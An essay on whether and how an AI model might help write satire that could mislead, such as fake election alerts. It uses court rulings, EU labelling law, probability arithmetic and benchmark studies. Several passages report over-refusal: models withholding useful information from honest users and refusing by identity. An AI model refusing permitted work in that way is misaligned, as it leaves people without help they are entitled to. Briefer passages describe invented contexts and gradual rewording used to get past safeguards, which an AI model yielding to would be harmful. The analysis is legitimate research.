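The judges did not need to decide whether Mackey was joking, because without an agreement his intent could not make him guilty of conspiracy. They said the jury was free to disbelieve him. They also did not hold that the memes were satire or that the Constitution protected them, and they assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 covers a plot to mislead voters about how to vote. Before the ruling, Lawfare, an American legal publication, had presented the appeal as a test of how far existing criminal law reaches lies about elections and how that fits with the First Amendment, and both questions are still open.

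The case may be most useful to an assistant as an example of how hard it is to establish a person's intent. Prosecutors had the man's posts and private messages, called 19 witnesses and questioned him in court, and people can still reasonably disagree about what he meant. An assistant has only a user's line about a satire page. The court also had a reason for caution that an assistant lacks, since a wrong conviction sends someone to prison, while a wrong refusal only denies a user a meme. The case is better evidence that intent is hard to judge than that such images do great damage, because nobody proved that the memes stopped anyone from voting.

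### Would the rule forbid Swift?

Critics of judging the output alone object that it would end deadpan satire, which depends on the author never admitting to the joke. *A Modest Proposal* is the obvious test. Swift's narrator calculates that Ireland could sell 100,000 one-year-olds a year for meat, then lists six advantages of the scheme, beginning with a fall in the number of Catholics. Near the end he dismisses sensible reforms, including a tax on absentee landlords, as not worth discussing.

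Most adults who read the whole essay today would recognize the satire, but a strict assistant might still turn Swift down. OpenAI's 2025 rules on hateful content reject a request for all the reasons why Christians should be put into camps, and Swift's list of advantages has much the same form. Taken literally, the list recommends killing the children of a religious group. An excerpt could be worse, because someone who copied only the first advantage would leave out the reforms that show whose side Swift was on.

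Defenders can reply by limiting the position, so that the assistant would decline only if a stranger would probably take the piece literally and acting on it could do harm that is grave or that a correction would come too late to undo. False voting instructions qualify, and so do a fake evacuation order, a fake drug recall and a bank's fake request for account details. Swift's proposal that the poor sell their children does not qualify, because a reader who took it literally would be appalled and would not act on it.

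With this limit, the rule allows most satire and usually gives the same result as trusting the user. That makes it easier to defend, but some cases remain awkward. A fabricated confession by a named schoolteacher might ruin her before anyone could correct it, so the assistant should count it as grave even though no reader would lose money or a vote. Parody of extremists is harder still. People fear that a convincing racist leaflet will persuade somebody, which would be a harm even if no single reader did anything irreversible. A defender of the rule could treat recruitment material as grave, as OpenAI does, and accept that the assistant won't write some good parodies of recruiters.

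A piece can be dangerous even if most strangers would probably not believe it. If a thousand people see a fake evacuation order and 990 of them laugh, the other ten may still drive onto a flooded road. For the gravest harms, then, a low rate of belief would be enough to justify a refusal, and the test becomes the rate of belief multiplied by the harm. The assistant is badly placed to estimate that rate because it has read the request, which presents the piece as a joke. A person or a second model given only the output would make a fairer estimate. OpenAI has already moved some way towards judging outputs by rewarding models in training for the safety of what they write, and not only for spotting suspicious requests.

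### Pigeon permits and a Wednesday election

Request A passes easily because almost any stranger would see the joke. The assistant writes the notice whether or not it believes the claim about the satire page, and it would give the same help to a user who never mentioned satire.

Request B fails even the limited test, because a stranger would probably believe the alert and learn the truth too late to vote. The assistant declines to write it, and would also decline if the request came through a satirical magazine's writing tool, with instructions from the publisher confirming that the staff write spoofs. Those instructions are far better evidence of honesty than a user's word, but the voter wouldn't see them either. A professional satirist could fairly complain that the assistant is ignoring the best information it has.

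Refusing would also achieve little, because anyone can type the alert without help. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 when it let its assistant translate or tidy up restricted material that a user had supplied, arguing that this added minimal risk and that simpler tools could do it. But even a small service such as translation can widen the audience. One of the two images Mackey posted was in Spanish, and it carried the false instructions to people who might have ignored the English one. If a user pasted in a finished alert about a Wednesday election and asked only for a Spanish translation, an assistant that judges outputs as a stranger would read them should refuse that too.

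## The case for making the satire visible in the output itself

Under the third position, the assistant believes the user about the satire page and helps with the joke, but makes the satire clear within the piece itself, so that copies show it too. An assistant that judges only what a stranger would read may refuse to help a satirist even when a small change like this would have kept the stranger from being misled.

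That evidence needs to be stronger when believing the piece would do more harm. The notice about the library closing early can be deadpan, but an alert about polling day needs a joke that hardly anyone could miss. Without this allowance, every spoof would have to make its joke obvious, and the third position would restrict deadpan humour more than the limited version of the second does.

### Where to put the joke

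The simplest signal is the word "satire" printed across the middle of a picture. But a label identifies the joke without adding to it, so most satirists would rather make the satire clear in the content.

Exaggeration is an old way to make satire recognizable from the text alone. If a user wants to mock a council's fines for littering, the assistant can raise the fine from £80 to £4 million. The exaggeration has to go well beyond what people already do or say in earnest, which is harder when the target is extremists than when it is a council. A leaflet that demands slightly more than real extremists do looks like the work of a more extreme group.

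Invented names show that a piece is satire only if they are absurd. Readers who live elsewhere would have no reason to doubt "Eastmarsh Borough Council", but few people would think the "Department for Pigeon Affairs" was real. Inventing the people as well protects real officials from being blamed for things they never said, but it doesn't work for a satirist who wants to mock a particular minister.

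A satirical piece should put something impossible in its first line, because link previews and phone notifications often show only that line. In a recording or a video, the absurdity should start early and continue throughout, because anyone can post a ten-second clip. It should also survive translation. The thirty-first of February is as impossible in Spanish as in English, but a pun on "poll" will probably be lost.

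### Rewriting the polling-day alert

In Request B, where polling day is really on Tuesday, the assistant could rewrite the headline in stages.

| Headline | What a stranger might believe | What the joke loses |
|---|---|---|
| Polling day moved to Wednesday | That they should vote on Wednesday | Nothing, but the text has no joke in it yet |
| Polling day moved to Wednesday (satire) | The same, once someone trims the last word | The straight face |
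| Polling day moved to Wednesday after official double-books church hall | The same, now with a reason | Very little |
| Ministry of Weekdays moves polling day to Wednesday | The same, if they are skimming | Some of the realism |
| Polling day moved to 31 February | That the vote is off, or that someone has mistyped the date | The believable date |
| Election office finds Tuesday on third attempt | That the office is hopeless and polling day is Tuesday | The imitation of an urgent alert, and the moment of being fooled |

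Saying that the vote has moved because the church hall is double-booked is funny, but it makes the alert more believable, since real events get moved for reasons like that. The Ministry of Weekdays is plainly invented, but the headline still contains a false date that someone could act on. The thirty-first of February gives no date anyone could act on, but the alert still claims that the vote has moved, and a hurried reader may notice only that claim.

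The last headline works because it drops the false claim. The next line could add that staff had already searched Wednesday and part of Thursday, and a reader who believed every word would still vote on the right day.

The original alert would have frightened the page's followers until they remembered which page they were reading. The rewrite loses that effect because it is only a joke about muddled officials. If the satirist wanted to mock people who believe whatever appears on their phones, the new headline no longer does so. When the assistant tells the user about the change, it should therefore offer another way to make the point, such as a sketch about a man who receives 14 election alerts and obeys them all. Request A needs neither a rewrite nor an alternative.

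On the invented figures used earlier, the original alert led to 590 lost votes, 490 of them because of honest users' pieces. Suppose the assistant gives everyone the version with the thirty-first of February, and 2 per cent of readers believe it instead of 50. The 98 stripped copies of honest pieces then lead to about 20 lost votes. If all 20 liars correct the date by hand, their copies still lead to 100, so the total is about 120. With the headline about finding Tuesday, the honest pieces should lead to no lost votes, even if everybody believed them. Refusing would do no better than that headline if the same liars typed the alert themselves.

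A liar might also try to get the assistant to do the editing. After getting the silly headline, the user could ask for a more official tone, then a shorter version, then a small correction to the date. None of these requests looks alarming alone, so the assistant has to apply the condition to every version, not just the first.

### How courts read a joke

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades, mostly in libel cases. They ask whether a reasonable reader would take the piece as a statement of fact, and the words on the page matter much more to that question than what the author privately intended.

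In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a well-known preacher, recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the foot of the page told readers not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine's publisher, Larry Flynt, had testified that he wanted to hurt Falwell, but the Court held that a public figure must also show a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.

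*New Times v. Isaacks*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2004, is closer to the kind of spoof an assistant might write. A Texas judge had ordered a 13-year-old boy detained over a violent Halloween story he wrote for school. The *Dallas Observer* responded with an unlabelled article in which the same judge detained a six-year-old girl for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. In the article, officials put the girl in ankle shackles after reviewing her disciplinary record, which included spraying a boy with pineapple juice. Some readers believed it, and the real judge and district attorney sued.

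They lost. The Texas court accepted that satire will always mislead some actual readers, and asked instead whether a reasonable reader of the whole article could take it as fact. It thought such a reader would recognize the satire from the accumulating absurdities, although no single sentence labeled it as satire.

In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), a federal appeals court applied the same test to a blog post. Joseph Farah's company had just published a book questioning Barack Obama's eligibility to be president, three weeks after Obama released his full birth certificate. *Esquire* ran a story with a breaking-news headline saying that Farah was withdrawing the book and having the copies pulped. When people took the story seriously, the magazine added a note saying it was satire. The court ruled for *Esquire* and remarked that not everyone gets satire immediately. It assumed a reader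 who knew about the controversy, was familiar with the blog and had time to think.

These rulings support judging a piece by its content, but the reasonable reader in court has the whole article and knows who published it, while the aunt in the family group chat may have only a screenshot of the headline. Courts also have reason to tolerate some confusion, because the alternative is to make a writer pay damages. Asking a satirist to accept a sillier headline is a much smaller burden, so an assistant can reasonably protect readers who know less than the one in *Farah*.

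### The Onion's objection

Anthony Novak's case shows what can happen when a satirist removes clues that he is joking. In 2016 he created a Facebook page that imitated the police department of Parma, Ohio. One post advertised an event at which sex offenders could get off the register by solving puzzles. When the department warned the public about the page, Novak copied the warning onto it, and he deleted comments that gave the joke away. Police arrested him, and he spent four days in jail. A jury acquitted him, and he then sued the city and the officers.

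In 2019, a federal appeals court said that legal protection for parody depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it, not the most gullible person on Facebook. But in 2022 it ruled against Novak in *Novak v. City of Parma*. The copied warning and deleted comments helped persuade the judges that officers could reasonably have thought he was breaking the law.

*The Onion*, a satirical American newspaper, filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. It argued that parody imitates its target closely enough to fool readers briefly, and that the criticism is effective because readers then discover the trick. A warning at the top would spoil this effect, the brief argued, and reasonable readers don't need one because they can recognise a parody from its content. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

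The brief's argument is strong against requiring labels but weaker against requiring absurdity. The brief claimed that *The Onion* had a daily readership of 4.3 trillion, and no judge needed a disclaimer to see that this was a joke. Many of the newspaper's headlines also meet the third position's standard. But the brief is right that a joke which gives itself away in the first line can't fool anyone even for a moment, and some good satire depends on that. Satirists can still use this effect when believing the joke would be harmless, as it would be for most deadpan comedy but not for fake voting instructions.

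### California's compulsory label

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a spoof campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice said she had been chosen as "the ultimate diversity hire", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls put "parody" in the title, and Elon Musk's repost took the video far beyond Kohls's followers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the video should be illegal. That September he signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

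One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who post such material. It covered digitally altered or generated audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic and that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice saying it had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". The lettering had to be so large that on many videos it would have filled the screen.

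Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary, and that the government may not force satirists to add words to their work. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California had offered to drop the rule on lettering, but Mendez replied that the state would then be singling out humour for labels when seriously deceptive material was arguably more harmful.

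He also found the law too vague. California had earlier told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, but at the final hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered the video. If the state could not apply its own test to the best-known example, an assistant will sometimes struggle to judge how a reasonable viewer would take a spoof.

Mendez did suggest narrower laws that might survive, including one limited to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Such a law would clearly cover Request B. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on an American legal blog, describes a similar argument by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also sued California. The Bee argued that Hawaii did not need to police parody because it already had a law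 against knowingly spreading false information about when and how to vote. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the disclaimer law in January 2026. It had required a disclaimer throughout each video, in letters at least as large as any other text.

The California ruling protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who had wanted to repost the Harris video, from enforcement of AB 2839. The state did not appeal, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, filed for some of the plaintiffs. The brief concerns the second law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The district court held that a federal statute protecting platforms from liability for their users' posts overrides AB 2655. California appealed that decision, and the two sides filed their main briefs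 in January and March 2026. In September, a federal judge ruled that Montana's disclaimer rule for negative political ads made with AI is probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

None of these rulings prevents an AI company from asking its model to write clearer satire, but the practical objection to labels applies no matter who requires them. Kohls had voluntarily labelled his video in the title, which could easily be dropped when the video was shared. California wanted a label inside the picture, which would have been hard to remove but would have covered the joke. An assistant can avoid both problems by writing the joke so that it is recognizable as satire without a label.

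### Europe's lighter duty for evident satire

The European Union also requires labels, but its requirement is lighter for satire. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally to make deep fakes, meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. They must normally disclose that the content is artificial. If the deep fake is part of an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, they need only disclose it in an appropriate way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work, as the law firm Philip Lee explains. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* adds that companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

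Satire qualifies for the lighter labelling duty only if it is "evidently" satirical. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* reports that the European Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July, interpret the lighter duty strictly. When a piece both informs and entertains, the full duty applies. A fake video bulletin about polling day would probably struggle to qualify for the lighter duty, because it looks like public information and contains no visible joke.

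The law firm Covington noted that under the Commission's draft guidelines, intent to deceive is irrelevant to whether something counts as a deep fake. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act* explains that the draft required a work's satirical character to be clearly recognisable from its format, its context and what the audience expects. A creator's word that a video was satire would therefore not be enough. A sketch could qualify partly because it appeared in a comedy programme, but a copied clip would lack that context.

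The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, with a separate commitment on artistic and creative works. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that the code calls for labels embedded in the content itself, which should help the labels survive when someone saves the file. But the labels identify the content as AI-generated, not as a joke. A voter could know that AI generated the newsreader and still believe the date.

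Under a separate rule for text, publishers must label AI-generated material that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. William Fry reports that the review must include fact-checking, which is poorly suited to satire. The rule itself is unlikely to cover satire, since a spoof is not really meant to inform. Article 50(4) is therefore a better guide for fake videos and recordings than for a one-line text alert.

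### The two buttons

Content moderators often have to decide whether a post is satire without speaking to its author. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating character cannot decide which of two buttons to press. The user had covered the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button said the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other said the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it.

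Facebook removed the post as hate speech, but in May 2021 the Oversight Board told the company to restore it. Most members thought the cartoon mocked the Turkish government for both denying the genocide and trying to justify it. They inferred this from the image, in which the two statements contradict each other and the character visibly struggles to choose. A minority thought the user's intention was not clear enough.

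The Board also learned that Facebook had an exception for satire that its public rules did not mention. It recommended publishing the exception and giving moderators enough time and local knowledge to assess satirical posts. Facebook agreed, which led to Meta's current rule on satirical posts.

The same approach could work for an assistant. When someone asks for a cartoon containing a hateful claim, the assistant can check whether the picture itself mocks the claim. If the mockery is too faint, the assistant can strengthen it before anyone else sees the picture, whereas Facebook's moderators could only keep or remove the post.

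### Which reader to imagine

The disagreement over the cartoon points to a weakness in any test based on a reasonable reader. To understand the joke, a reader has to know that Turkish governments have denied the genocide. Someone who doesn't may see only two insults to Armenians. Political loyalties can also affect how people read satire, since those who already think the worst of a politician may believe an absurd confession. A viewer who dislikes Harris might believe she really called herself a diversity hire, even if other viewers could tell that the fake Harris was a joke.

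Even an impossible headline may not prevent confusion. Alliance Defending Freedom says that Snopes, a fact-checking website, consulted 15 sources before concluding that a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" had no basis in fact. The fact-check does not show that many people believed the article, and the group's lawyers had an interest in making fact-checkers look foolish. But they also argue in their brief that people disagree about what counts as satire, and that AB 2655 made this worse by exempting satire without defining it.

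An assistant could handle this by imagining a different reader depending on the stakes. For the pigeon permits, an average adult is good enough. For anything about voting, medicine or evacuation, the assistant should imagine a likely reader who would struggle to spot the joke, such as a first-time voter reading in a second language. The European guidelines contain a similar idea. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the expectations of the foreseeable audience help determine what counts as a deep fake, and the threshold is lower when that audience includes children or vulnerable groups.

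This makes the assistant more cautious about a few subjects without requiring all comedy to suit the most literal-minded reader. The assistant will still have blind spots. For example, an assistant trained on Turkish history may overestimate how many readers know it, and a joke it treats as obvious could confuse many of them. A better check for serious subjects would be to have people or models that haven't seen the request read the output and report whether they take it literally.

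### When a copy leaves out the joke

The satire in the two-buttons cartoon depends on the contrast between the buttons. Both buttons are in the image, so the satire is still there when someone saves the file. But if someone crops the image to a single button, only plain genocide denial or plain hatred is left.

A writer can make satire harder to quote misleadingly by putting the false claim and the absurdity in the same short phrase. "Polling day moved to 31 February" works better than a realistic alert followed by a ridiculous second paragraph. For the most dangerous subjects, the assistant should also check that no part of the piece would give harmful instructions if it circulated alone. The headline about the office finding Tuesday passes this check because no fragment of it gives the wrong day.

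Longer pieces can't meet that standard in every line. A two-minute parody of a politician's speech needs some ordinary sentences so that it still sounds like the politician and the absurd lines stand out. The assistant can leave the harmless ordinary lines alone and be cautious with any line in which the politician appears to resign, declare war or tell people not to vote.

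## How much a stated purpose tells the assistant

The three positions differ first on what the assistant should conclude when a user says that a piece is satire. The claim is evidence if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones do, even though anyone can make it.

### When a claim of satire is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same spoof and 50 of them mean to mislead an audience, so that the deceiver share, *d*, is 5 per cent. The other 950 are satirists, and 90 per cent of them, or 855 people, mention their purpose. If 30 per cent of the deceivers also call the piece satire, they add another 15. The assistant then hears the claim from 870 people, of whom 15, or about 1.7 per cent, are deceivers. In general the share is

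*d* × *q* / (*d* × *q* + (1 − *d*) × *r*),

where *q* is the fraction of deceivers who say the piece is satire and *r* is the fraction of satirists who do.

If 90 per cent of the deceivers learn to claim satire, 45 of them make the claim alongside the 855 satirists, and *d* is back at 5 per cent. The assistant learns nothing from the claim, however sincere it sounds. The claim can even count against the user. If only half of the satirists mention satire but every deceiver does, deceivers make up about 9.5 per cent of the people who mention it.

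Not stating a purpose is also evidence. In the first example, 130 people don't state their purpose, and 35 of them (27 per cent) are deceivers. An assistant that trusts people more for mentioning satire should, by the same arithmetic, trust people less for not mentioning it. This disadvantages the other 95, who are satirists who thought the joke was obvious.

*q* is also likely to rise once users learn that mentioning satire gets them help. Economists call such a claim cheap talk because it takes no money or effort to make.

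This weakens the first position less than it might seem. Even when the claim is worthless as evidence, 95 per cent of the people asking are honest, and a developer may think that is enough reason to help them. But that reason depends on how honest people who make the request generally are, not on what this user said, so the assistant should give the same help to someone who never mentioned satire.

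These figures are invented. A developer would have to estimate them separately for each type of request, since people probably lie about their purpose more often when they ask for a fake election alert than when they ask for a notice about pigeons.

### What intent leaves out

Knowing the user's purpose does not tell the assistant whether the piece will keep its framing. Suppose that deceivers always post without framing and that every post reaches an audience of the same size. The deceivers' share of the unframed copies is then

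*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *s*),

where *s* is again the stripping rate. With *d* at 5 per cent and *s* at 30 per cent, the 50 deceivers' pieces circulate alongside 285 stripped pieces by satirists, so deceivers account for about 15 per cent of the unframed copies. If *s* is only 1 per cent, fewer than 10 satirists' pieces lose their framing, and the deceivers' share is about 84 per cent.

The stripping rate therefore determines how much good it does to learn what the user intends. The table uses the same invented figures.

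| What the assistant knows about 1,000 users | Deceivers | Unframed copies if *s* is 30% | Unframed copies if *s* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they asked for | 50 | 335 | 60 |
| They all say it is satire, as 90% of satirists and 30% of deceivers do | 17 | 312 | 27 |
| They are all certainly satirists | 0 | 300 | 10 |

A user's claim of satire more than halves the number of unframed copies if satire rarely loses its framing, but barely changes it if satire often does. In the second case, even detecting every false claim would remove only about a tenth of the unframed copies.

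Crediting the stated purpose is therefore most defensible when stripping is rare and few deceivers have learned to mention satire. An assistant that ignores the claim and judges only what a stranger would read loses very little when stripping is common, but it discards useful information when stripping is rare. Making the joke visible in the piece helps most when honest satirists' work is often stripped. If *s* is 1 per cent, most unframed copies come from people who would willingly delete the joke, and the assistant would gain more from better evidence about the user.

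If each deceiver's post instead reaches ten times as many people as a joke stripped of its context, the deceivers' 15 per cent of the copies would account for 64 per cent of the views. Knowing who is lying would then be useful even at the higher stripping rate, which is one reason to look at how real satire spreads before choosing a rule.

### How much more help a good reason gets

An assistant's credit gap is how much more often it complies when a user says a request is for satire than when the user gives no purpose. Researchers have run similar comparisons with other purposes, such as coursework or security testing, and most measured the quality or safety of the answers as well as refusals.

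People think context matters. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) paired harmful-looking requests with descriptions of the situation and asked crowd workers whether it would be safe to answer. Each of the 450 requests had one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pair, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Context had a substantial effect on their judgments, which was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Seven AI models judged the same pairs, and the commercial ones in particular often disagreed with people about the safe contexts. The models were judging safety, so the results are not refusal rates. The contexts were also formal descriptions of a situation, which are better information than a stranger's word.

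Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how models respond when users give a reason for a request. They gave nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45 innocent-looking requests and 440 harmful-looking ones from *CASE-Bench*. Each request appeared with no motive, a good one and a bad one. For example, a user asking for a list of classic jokes was either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone hoping to reuse the jokes to offend particular groups.

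The models often answered the innocent-looking requests when the motive was good and held back in various ways when it was bad. They refused the harmful-looking requests more often whatever the motive, though the motive affected how they refused. Zheng and colleagues describe these shifts in words and charts but give no overall percentage. Satire is also harder for an assistant to judge than these requests, because a deceiver will hardly ever admit to a bad motive.

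A later experiment, *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of a stated purpose more exactly. It collected 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, and made a checklist of what each user needed to know. When 14 models saw only the request, their answers covered between 10.5 and 37.6 per cent of the checklist, depending on the model. When the same message also stated the purpose, they covered between 25.1 and 72.1 per cent, so the models had been leaving out information they already had. GPT-5.4 rose from 31.4 to 63.2 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 20.2 to 45.9 per cent, while their answers became hardly any more harmful.

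Every user in that experiment was honest by design, so it measures how much honest people lose when a model has no information about their purpose. The experiment didn't test how much liars gain when a model accepts a false one.

### When a good reason backfires

Explaining a request does not always make newer models more likely to help. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 computer-security tasks, each with safer and riskier parts. It compared requests without a stated reason to requests with one of four reasons: a lab assignment, work on a company's security team, a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems) or a benchmark of AI models.

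Users' stated reasons made little difference to how GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash responded. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without a reason, but when the user gave one, its rate of helping with safe requests fell from 53.4 per cent to between 37.0 and 50.7 per cent, depending on the reason. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests when the user gave a reason, with its refusal rate falling from 54.5 per cent to between 20.8 and 50.6 per cent.

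So the same few sentences made one model less useful to honest people and another more useful to anyone with a risky request. The drop for Opus 5.5 would be consistent with Bayes' rule if deceivers explained themselves more often than honest users did, but it may simply come from content filters. In the full benchmark of 430 tasks, content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5 per cent of the refusals recorded for the seven proprietary models. Such a filter could be triggered by the words "penetration test", whether or not the user was honest. Similarly, even if a developer trained a model to accept claims of satire, a separate filter could still block the spoofs.

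The wording of a request can matter even when its purpose stays the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, plus four rewordings of each ambiguous version, for 805 prompts in total. Across 20 models, an average of 53 per cent of the ambiguous tasks got safe answers to all five wordings, 21 per cent got unsafe answers to all five, and 25 per cent got safe answers to some wordings and unsafe answers to others. Two satirists with the same purpose could therefore get different treatment if they worded their requests differently.

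Models almost never refused the ambiguous requests outright, so safety depended on the type of help they gave. Their answers were unsafe 19 per cent of the time when they turned the request into a safer task, compared with 58 per cent when they stayed on the original topic but kept to generalities. This gives some support to changing a spoof's content rather than writing a vaguer version, although the tasks concerned fraud, privacy and similar subjects, not comedy. The scores are also approximate because an AI grader produced them. In a check on the ambiguous requests, its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

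People tend to prefer vague help to a refusal, however. In a second part of the 2025 study, Zheng and colleagues had 480 people play users with good or bad motives and rate 3,840 responses. Answers that seemed cooperative but left out anything specific drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. The assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings. A satirist might therefore accept a vague answer more happily than a refusal, but Anthropic counts quietly watering down an answer as a failing, and Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that watered-down answers may not be safe either.

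### The missing test of satire

None of these experiments compares a request labelled as satire with the same request without the label, so they don't measure how much difference the label makes. The results for coursework and security testing are a poor substitute, because a student who explains her coursework tells the model what she will do with the information, while a satirist also predicts how other people will read the piece.

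*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on comedy. It uses 80 templates for joke requests, one of them for "a satirical Twitter thread", and varies who tells the joke and who is its target. Across 33 identities and five models, this came to 48,400 requests that named both the teller and the target. But no version of the satire request left out the satirical purpose, so the experiment shows how identity affects refusals, not how satire does.

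Refusals depended heavily on who was mocking whom. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher when a wealthy person mocked a poor one than when a poor person mocked a wealthy one. The gap for Grok 4 was only 3.8 points. In one example using the satirical thread, a model wrote a joke from an Asian speaker about a stupid White person but refused when the identities were swapped. Many comedians would defend some of this difference, since mocking the powerful is an old convention of satire. Kim and colleagues object that the models treat identity as a stand-in for harm. Some of these models are now well out of date, but the results show that two people with the same stated purpose may not get the same credit for it.

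### Conversation history

People sometimes invent a context to get past a model's safeguards, so better evidence of purpose must be something liars rarely have or find hard to produce, such as a long record of writing spoofs. Suppose that 60 per cent of satirists have months of comedy in the assistant's memory, but only 5 per cent of deceivers do. For a user with such a record, *d* falls from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

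For everyone else, including newcomers, people who use several assistants and people who switched off the memory feature because they didn't want a company to keep their jokes about politicians, it rises to about 11 per cent. None of them has done anything suspicious, but protecting their privacy has made them look twice as likely to be lying. It would be kinder for a developer to let the record count only in a user's favour, but users with a record would still get more benefit of the doubt, so giving up privacy would still be rewarded.

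A user's history also contains much more than evidence of satire. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, added invented biographies to requests and found that GPT-3.5 refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often when they asked for censored or illegal information. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions the user would probably dislike. Even the American football team a user supported affected how often it refused. If a current assistant did the same, a lifelong conservative could have trouble getting help with a satire of liberal arguments written in a liberal's voice, even though satirists often write in the voice of someone they disagree with.

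Later work found similar problems in models newer than GPT-3.5. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave non-binary users different answers from men on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of questions, in applications that included medical advice and eligibility for government benefits.

How a user reveals an identity can also affect whether a model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to respond to the openings of Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Refusals increased when the user said he was Black. They fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, with no stated identity. Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect prompts with the help of a language model, so real speakers might get different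 results. But the tasks were identical, and it would be hard to argue that a user's dialect is evidence of whether he is a satirist.

An assistant could reduce these problems by checking the user's history only for relevant facts, such as whether the user has written spoofs before. Current models may not be able to do this reliably.

### What the developer says about the app

A description from the developer intrudes less on the user's privacy, because the assistant can learn about the setting from the instructions in a satirical magazine's writing tool without learning anything about the particular writer. The description is also harder to exploit than a user's claim in a chat, because a liar would have to get into the magazine's tool or set up their own app. It still isn't proof, since anyone with a developer account can write instructions for a magazine that doesn't exist.

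The developer may also know something that the user can't promise. Suppose the magazine's tool sends each picture straight to its website with the magazine's name printed across the middle. The assistant then has evidence about how often pictures lose their context, as well as how many users mean to deceive. A statement that the staff are honest would reduce the hypothetical 335 copies without context to 300 at best. If the printed name also cut the rate at which pictures lose their context from 30 per cent to 5, the number would fall to 50. An assistant that judges the output as a stranger would read it could accept this evidence too, if the name makes the joke clear, because the stranger would see the name.

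Giving a satire claim more credit when the developer's instructions support it would treat users unequally. Staff at an established magazine would get more freedom than a teenager with a satire page and 40 followers, even if the teenager is funnier and just as honest. Amateurs mostly use general-purpose apps, where the developer's instructions are unlikely to mention satire. A fair rule would give the magazine credit for its safeguards, such as printing its name on the piece, and offer the same safeguards to the teenager.

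### Asking a question

The assistant can ask a clarifying question to learn more without searching old conversations. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health support, found that both users and professionals wanted models to ask such questions before refusing, though they recognised the trade-offs. One professional said that if a client asked where to find methamphetamine, she would want to know what the client was really seeking.

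Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in simulated conversations that users got more useful answers when they explained their purpose after an unhelpful reply. Answers that followed an explanation covered 16.4 percentage points more of the study's checklist than the model's average, while answers that followed a complaint about the refusal or a simple rewording covered 7.1 points less. In one example, a user who had asked how to impersonate Taylor Swift on Instagram explained that he was studying how fan and parody accounts work.

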